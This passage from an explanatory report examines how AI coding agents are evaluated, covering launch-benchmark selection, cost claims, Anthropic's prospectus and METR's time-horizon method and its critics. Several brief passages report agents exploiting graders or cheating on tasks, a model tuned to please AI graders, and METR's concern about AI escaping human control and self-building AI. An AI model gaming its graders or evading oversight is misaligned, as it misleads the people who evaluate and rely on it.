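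Between May and December 2026, Cognition's revenue grew about 2.8 times and its valuation tripled. This does not prove that investors priced the company on revenue alone, since they were paying for expected growth, but the record shows a much closer link between valuation and revenue than between valuation and benchmark scores. Cognition's pitch had also shifted towards revenue and usage. PYMNTS's *Cognition Raises $1 Billion to Expand AI-Powered Software Engineer* (2026) describes the company's emphasis in May on usage, revenue and customers' results, including a Mercedes-Benz modernisation project cut from eight months to eight days. The December announcement contains no benchmark result. It cites revenue, named customers and a 95% rise since September in the number of Devin's pull requests that customers merge each day.

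These numbers also measure work that an agent does without much help, and a company can try to raise them too. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026) reports that the share of Cognition's own code written by Devin rose from 13% in December 2025 to 89% in May 2026. A merged pull request is better evidence than a passed test in one respect, because a customer has accepted the change into its own software. But the number of merged pull requests would rise if Devin split its changes into smaller pieces or if reviewers looked less carefully. Careful review matters because Cognition's *Devin annual performance review 2025* says that people still have to review the code, since a program cannot easily verify its quality.

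### Launch tables

Companies that train large models choose new benchmarks for almost every launch. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Engadget's article on the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, highlights Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work on which the model scored 59.3%.

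GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists nine benchmarks in OpenAI's launch graphs: Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science, the Vals Science Index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, BenchCAD, FrontierCode, Harvey LAB-AA, GDPval v2 and Automation Bench. OpenAI published other results too, but these were the ones it featured most prominently, and they include neither version of SWE-bench. OpenAI may have left SWE-bench out because it had found large numbers of broken tasks in two audits, because the benchmark no longer left room to show a lead, or for both reasons. Anthropic had kept SWE-bench for Claude Opus 4.7 but excluded the memorised problems.

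OpenAI runs one of the nine, GDPval v2, as an internal test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also cites LifeVal, a second in-house test, of everyday tasks. Outsiders wrote the other eight, but some of them have business with OpenAI. Cognition, which was once tested on a coding benchmark, now supplies one, FrontierCode, for other companies' launches. Harvey, the legal-software company that LAB-AA is named after, tested GPT-6 Astra early and praised it in OpenAI's September launch post. These ties do not make the tests biased, and a company that builds products on several models has good reason to measure them properly. But OpenAI decided which results to display and at what settings, and Mowshowitz calls the results "somewhat selected" in the company's favour.

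OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* relies on another kind of evidence, the customer's private test. In it, the trading firm Jane Street reports state-of-the-art results on its internal coding benchmarks and says the model's code needs less revision before use. A private test is hard to contaminate because its problems are not on the web, but readers cannot check it, and a company launching a model has no reason to quote a customer whose test went badly.

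Early users' opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra were much worse than its scores suggested. Every, a 30-person company that tests new models on its own work, reported that nobody on its team who tried the model switched back to it. People working on hard mathematics, however, were often enthusiastic. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That would be a Goodhart effect with consequences for customers. But his evidence consists of volunteered opinions, which can't establish whether OpenAI's training caused the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company still had work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

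### Cost per task

In November OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra largely on price. Most of the graphs that Mowshowitz describes plot each model's score against its cost. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best scores are often similar, but OpenAI's models cost much less. One claim is that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains how OpenAI made that comparison. Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, which is below its maximum, and Fable 5.2 ran at its maximum. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had been used. If OpenAI used the same measure in September, its figures imply that Fable scored about 59%, and full marks on all nine missing tasks would have added only about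 three points. The reasoning setting matters more because it affects the cost. On an index run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, Fable scores 65 at its maximum setting and Astra scores 62. The two tie when Fable runs at xhigh, so a buyer willing to accept Astra's score doesn't need to pay for Fable's most expensive mode.

OpenAI also claims that on Agents' Last Exam the new Astra costs less than a third as much as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports a smaller saving on the independent Artificial Analysis index, where the average cost per task fell 36%, from $6.24 to $4.00. OpenAI also reports that the model used 22% fewer output tokens on GDPval v2, and it cut its prices per token (the unit of text by which it bills developers) by 20%. Together these would reduce the cost of output by 38%, about the same saving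 as on the index. Both claims can be true, but OpenAI chose to feature the benchmarks that show the larger saving.

Index scores are hard to compare across launches. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points in September, in notes that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. By November the model's score was about 57, presumably because the firm had revised the index.

Few individual users pay the prices used in these graphs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose estimates Mowshowitz quotes in a later issue, estimated the value, at developer prices, of the use that a $200 monthly subscription allows. A ChatGPT subscription allows about $3,540 of use on GPT-6.2 Astra. A Claude subscription allows $2,460 on Fable 5.2 but $11,726 on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The same $200 therefore buys more than three times as much Opus 5.5 as Astra, measured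 at developer prices, and OpenAI's cost comparisons do not reflect this.

### How long an agent runs

Some companies advertise how long an agent kept going, with claims such as "worked for 30 hours". This figure measures the agent's own working time. It can be confused with a time horizon, which is based on the time a skilled person would need.

In Brown's test of the Upwork job, Devin ran for six hours without finishing work that took Brown 36 minutes. The job counts as a 36-minute task however long an agent spends on it. Answer.AI also found that Devin could spend days on tasks that looked straightforward, sometimes pursuing impossible solutions. Cognition imposed the 45-minute limit for SWE-bench because Devin could run indefinitely, according to its technical report. A long running time can mean that an agent has not recognised that it is failing.

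A better agent may also finish sooner. In the Dutch version of its launch post, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's shorter running time as an advantage. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A company advertising endurance could have presented the longer time as the achievement.

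A long run shows that an agent can keep working without someone restarting it, which earlier agents often could not do. To judge how difficult the job was, a buyer would also need to know how long it takes a person, whether the result worked, how often someone intervened and how many other attempts failed. A successful run chosen from many has the same selection problem as the best of twenty benchmark runs.

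### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is a rare example of what an AI company tells investors in the formal filing required for a public share offering, rather than in a launch post. Accounts of the filing concentrate on revenue, customers and risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that most of that loss was an accounting charge, because financing that converts into Anthropic shares rose in value with the company. He puts cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion.

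The strongest claim in the prospectus is that Claude's enterprise adoption is the fastest "of any technology in history", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which also reports the prospectus's warning that revenue will not keep growing at comparable rates. An earlier version, described in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, disclosed that two customers had supplied nearly a quarter of the previous year's revenue and that many large clients had no long-term contract. Those clients can switch to another model quickly, so benchmark scores could affect revenue without appearing in a prospectus.

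Revenue is an imperfect measure of useful work because it records only what customers spend. PYMNTS reports that Uber exceeded its AI budget as staff used more of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The extra spending counts towards Anthropic's growth whether or not Uber got its money's worth. However, Uber can stop paying, which would reduce Anthropic's revenue but not its benchmark scores.

Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that customers respond to something other than headline scores. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Together with the half-year total, this implies that revenue grew almost 150% in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality in practice. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and Anthropic's data retention rules put some customers off Fable. Yet Fable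 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by five points on the Artificial Analysis index in September. Mowshowitz also mentions a seasonal dip as a possible cause, and growth this fast would probably have slowed anyway.

The prospectus does pitch one form of autonomy directly to investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build their successors, and the filing warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes this prospect as a danger because flaws in one model could pass to the next and new models could arrive faster than Anthropic can evaluate them. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors who accept the plan have a financial interest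 in how much of Anthropic's research its models can do without people.

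## How METR calculates a time horizon, and how far the number can be trusted

A score of 80% on a coding benchmark does not show whether the tasks would take a programmer ten minutes or ten hours. METR, the group that asked maintainers to review SWE-bench patches, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as a measure with a more familiar unit, time.

METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, made in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. METR therefore expected the model to succeed about half the time on tasks from its collection that take a skilled person that long. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

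### From timed people to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people between about one second and 30 hours. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be to write a single function, while the longest include machine-learning research problems. A program grades every answer as a pass or a fail.

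METR hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to find out how long each task takes. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and about four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, METR counts the task as two hours long, while an ordinary average would make it two and a half. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

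Each agent then attempts the same tasks. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a harness by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each of the remaining tasks. Staff also look for runs that exploited the grader, and how they scored those runs later made a large difference for two OpenAI models.

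An agent's success rate usually falls gradually as tasks get longer, with many exceptions. METR summarises this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

The number h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the logarithm is zero and p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which only changes the units of β.)

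The same two numbers determine the horizon at every other success rate. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by ln 4 / β doublings, or about 1.39 / β.

### Claude Opus 4.5, step by step

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes at its first measurement, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between 80% and 50%, so the slope is 1.39 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. Each doubling of the task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

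A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes. Multiplying 2.27 by the slope gives 0.92, and e^0.92 gives odds of about 2.5 to one, or a 71% chance of success. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, and the same calculation gives a 43% chance. A model with a horizon of almost five hours should therefore fail nearly three in ten one-hour tasks and still complete more than four in ten eight-hour ones.

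These percentages are averages over different tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. If repeated attempts were independent, an agent would pass all its attempts at a task or fail all of them about 60% of the time. In fact this happened 83% of the time, so an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

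The curve is much less useful at its ends. On the numbers above, Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explains why in a list of the method's limitations he wrote for METR. He thinks a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%, and METR would have to put its horizon at zero.

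### Seven years of measurements

| Model (release) | Original task set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
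| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | 14.5 hours, later corrected to 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | – | At least 16 hours |

The two columns show what happened when METR revised its tasks in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a grader had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. At the same time, METR switched from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Running the original tasks on the new software changed o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes, but most of the overall change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

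The time horizon estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. METR summarises the trend as a doubling time, the number of days it takes the longest horizon of any model to double.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
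| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest models. The choice of period matters a lot, since a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of the tasks, so their curves drop to 50% only near the long end of the collection, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake also tended to lower the horizons of weak models, so it made growth look a little faster than it was.

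Opus 4.5 had three different 50% horizon estimates in less than a year, although the model had not changed. METR first estimated 289 minutes, then 320 in January. The corrected figure is about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

By May, METR was running out of long tasks. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks take 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. If a model solves most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops below half.

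METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its results included longer tasks and some tasks that call for judgment. The doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, which falls between the January figures for models since 2024 and since 2023. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

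### How far one model's number can move

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, allowing repeats. It fits a new curve to each random sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For the first estimate of Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

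The new tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but it was wide again for the next model, Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the collection has few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long they take.

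METR also recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using several other methods that it considered reasonable.

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
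| Making both of the last two changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model gets credit for easy tasks that it failed, yet its 50% horizon falls by a quarter. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and make it cross 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

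The third row adjusts for error in the human times METR assigned to tasks. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks at the top of the list are probably there because their times came out too long by chance. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero error. The result is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon from zero to 60%.

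The fourth row covers whether models had seen the tasks before, a question raised by earlier cases. About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems, including one that it solved every time and its predecessor never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this type. METR thinks the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The remaining tasks are private, so a company can't train on them directly, although it can train on similar ones.

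All these figures lie within the published interval, though the last is at the lower edge. Most of the alternative methods also give lower estimates of the 50% horizon for recent models, so 12 hours is probably too high.

The 80% horizon is no more reliable. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, and The Decoder concluded that the model mainly did better on long tasks. But the penalty that METR later removed had lowered 80% horizons for all models, and errors in the human times lower them further. METR also derives both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and lower the 80% horizon, even though the model has not got worse at anything.

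Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. He also points out that METR's tasks were far from exhausted at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point by putting Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at only about four hours. A chart of 80% horizons can therefore track more capable models before the tasks run out, but it depends more on the choice of curve. The methods METR tried on Opus 4.6 gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about 2 at 80%.

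### Equal steps in time and unequal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, treating the AI systems as pupils and the tasks as questions. They let the relationship between human time and difficulty curve to fit the data instead of assuming a straight line.

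The line was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Horizons rose through this range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of around 4 minutes, and the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes.

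Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fitting. Both versions of their model did better than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

However, when Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's series, apart from the scale. So METR's numbers seem to track a real ability, at least on these tasks, and the main problem is the unit. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth, but they warned that the straight-line relationship may not continue for tasks longer than 30 hours.

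*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same increase in heat, so a doubling on any chart may be a large improvement or a small one. The flat stretch is an example. For the same reason, faster growth in the horizon does not by itself prove that AI is improving faster.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems solved by programming. It also tried a different curve, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same way and gave horizons of similar size. The study concludes that the horizon usefully summarizes a model's results on one set of tasks but does not explain why the model fails on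 harder ones.

The horizon can also vary with the kind of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Sometimes human time hardly predicts success. Expensive jobs presumably take longer, but Kwa mentions that in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with the models' success rate, and he doesn't know why.

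### The tasks and the people METR timed

In *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer, Nathan Witkin criticizes both the tasks and the timing in METR's method, and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He starts with differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real ones. A program can grade every METR task, the agent never has to deal with other agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR had also rated the tasks on 16 signs of "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

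A raw success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks were, since long tasks would lower it even if messiness had no effect. The models also date from early 2025 or before, when the best horizon was about an hour. But METR agrees with much of the argument, and tells readers that its tasks are "much 'cleaner'" than real work and that agents do considerably worse when a person judges the whole result.

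Witkin also suspected contamination. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the main part of the original collection, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR's later comparison of public and private tasks suggests this made little difference for most models. But METR counted fewer public tasks than Witkin's figures suggest, so its comparison may have missed some.

His other criticisms concern the people who did the tasks. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and used about three successful times per task in its results. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more, but it added bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest. Suppose someone earns $100 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average. Working an extra hour earns them $100, while losing the prize for the fastest time costs them $400. It is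 hard to tell which incentive was stronger.

There are other reasons to think the human times are too long. METR's workers came to each task with no background, like new employees or freelancers, and METR says someone familiar with the project would be faster. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster too. If the human times are too long, so are the horizons.

One error instead makes the horizons too short. METR ignores people's failed attempts, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But someone who gives up after six hours has given some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

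### Why the trend is firmer than its points

If METR's workers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. Correcting the error would move every point on a logarithmic chart down by the same distance and leave the slope of the line unchanged. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, so at 196 days per doubling, it would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by less than two years.

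The total growth is much larger than these errors. The estimated time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of more than 20,000, or about 14 doublings in seven years. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours 20 minutes, there would still have been about 13 doublings.

ErnestScribbler tested how errors in the human times, including uncertain averages and tasks that no one had completed, affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

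This check covers only errors in timing. METR's own revision of its tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, so the choice of tasks affects the trend more than the timing errors that ErnestScribbler tested. The slope would also change if the errors differed between short and long tasks. METR might have assigned its best engineers to the hardest tasks, for example. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the long tasks have estimated times, so if METR tends to overestimate or underestimate them, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

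METR has found similar exponential trends on benchmarks in other fields, so an error specific to its own tasks would matter less. Witkin replied on Transformer that those benchmarks have many of the same faults, including guessed times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies are "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". The benchmarks' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

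The measurements are good evidence that the length of self-contained software tasks AI agents can complete has grown rapidly since 2019, doubling every three to seven months depending on the period. They do not settle how the trend will continue. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and agreed about the past, but they made very different predictions.

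The evidence for a recent acceleration depends heavily on a few models. Lee notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell how much of the jump was real. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote about these results. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to find the same tasks difficult. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

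A single horizon also does not show which jobs someone can hand over to an agent. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The tasks came from the company's own work, not a benchmark. Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon does not halve the human work, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

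## The time-horizon graph in the press, in finance and in forecasts

METR built the time horizon to track a safety risk. Its president, Chris Painter, recalls in *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's finance podcast Odd Lots, that when the group started, the best reason not to worry about AI systems escaping human control was that they could hardly do anything on their own. METR wanted to know when this stopped being true. After it released the graph in March 2025, journalists, investors, forecasters and AI companies used it to support claims about stock prices, jobs and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a skilled person can.

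### From social media to Wall Street

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objected that people who posted METR's graph on social media made claims about tasks in general, although METR had measured software tasks and made no such claims. Witkin quotes a 2025 letter in which Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote that METR's benchmark was where many people first came across the argument that AI would matter a great deal.

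In early 2026, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the graph also got a lot of press coverage, much of it about how people misread it. MIT Technology Review called it the most misunderstood graph in AI. *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (Thompson, 2026) proposed an update to Goodhart's law, in which a measure gains popularity and loses precision when it becomes a meme.

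The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a column syndicated from The New York Times, says it is "only a slight exaggeration" that the time-horizon chart is holding up the global stock market, but it doesn't name a fund that has traded on the chart. Tracy Alloway, who co-hosts Odd Lots, also said that many investment decisions rest on METR's charts. Painter told her that venture capitalists sometimes get in touch but that METR doesn't hear much from investment firms. Investors can use a public graph without contacting METR, so his answer is only weak evidence against her claim.

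### Sequoia's advice to founders

The venture capital firm Sequoia published *2026: This is AGI* on 14 January 2026. The article defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and concludes that it has arrived in the form of agents that work on long tasks. Sequoia writes that if there is one exponential curve to bet on, it is the performance of these agents. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time, the firm predicts that by 2028 agents will reliably complete tasks that take an expert a day, by 2034 tasks that take a year, and by 2037 tasks that take a century. It advises founders to build products that do work instead of products that talk, and to consider charging for outcomes.

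Sequoia's date for when agents can do a day's work follows from METR's trend. Sequoia starts from about 30 minutes of reliable work, close to METR's first estimate of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 at 80% success. Going from half an hour to eight hours takes four doublings, which at seven months each would end in May 2028. Progress on software tasks has been faster since Sequoia's forecast. According to Naam's figure, Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80% horizon of about four hours.

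The meaning of the later dates is less clear. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, while METR's tasks are self-contained. In the list of limitations he wrote for METR, Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could finish a three-year project alone or would need the feedback a manager usually gives. He thinks there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve interacting with a person.

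Sequoia's examples of a century's work, such as cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials or searching every customer support ticket ever filed, also differ from what METR measures. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them at once. By the same rule, searching a century's worth of support tickets is a very large number of short tasks, which an agent could do without a long time horizon.

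### Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself

Anthropic used the graph as outside evidence in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors. The essay's evidence begins with the time horizon, which Anthropic describes as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own". Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, compared with seven in earlier years. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), published in Fortune on 5 June, presented the essay as a warning that came with a call for a global pause in development.

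This wording is looser than METR's. Anthropic uses "reliably" for a 50% success rate, which the passage doesn't mention. It also writes that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, which sounds like running time. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour and a half, although METR's estimates before its March correction were 56 and 60 minutes.

Anthropic's forecast is more careful. If the trend holds, it expects that in 2026 AI will become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every four months would bring this to about 68 hours in December, well over a working week, and to about 540 hours, or three months of full-time work, by the end of 2027. Anthropic therefore predicted less than a literal extrapolation of its own figures. It also acknowledges that public benchmarks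 can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and relies on internal data for that.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

In the original paper, METR forecast that if the trend carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Kwa still considers the slope of the trend, and the date of 2030 for a horizon of one working month (167 hours), more important than any single model's score. Later measurements suggest an earlier date. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, which would end in spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in spring 2027 at the 3.6 months that METR estimated in November 2026.

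The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the graph for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass people. To estimate when AI could replace the best programmers, the group extended METR's trend and allowed for each doubling to come faster than the last. It has since published a new forecasting model, and Witkin quotes the group as calling METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

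Kwa finds the argument for faster doublings plausible. An AI that could do everything a person can would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so at some point growth would have to be faster than exponential. But there is little data on how much faster. In the AI Futures model, one number, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. According to Kwa, changing this number can move the predicted arrival of the first "automated coder", an AI that could take over all of a company's coding, from 2028 to 2050.

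A calculation simpler than the group's model shows how this happens. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 10% less time than the last, the same time, or 10% more. In each case, fourteen doublings bring the horizon to about 197,000 hours, roughly a century of full-time work.

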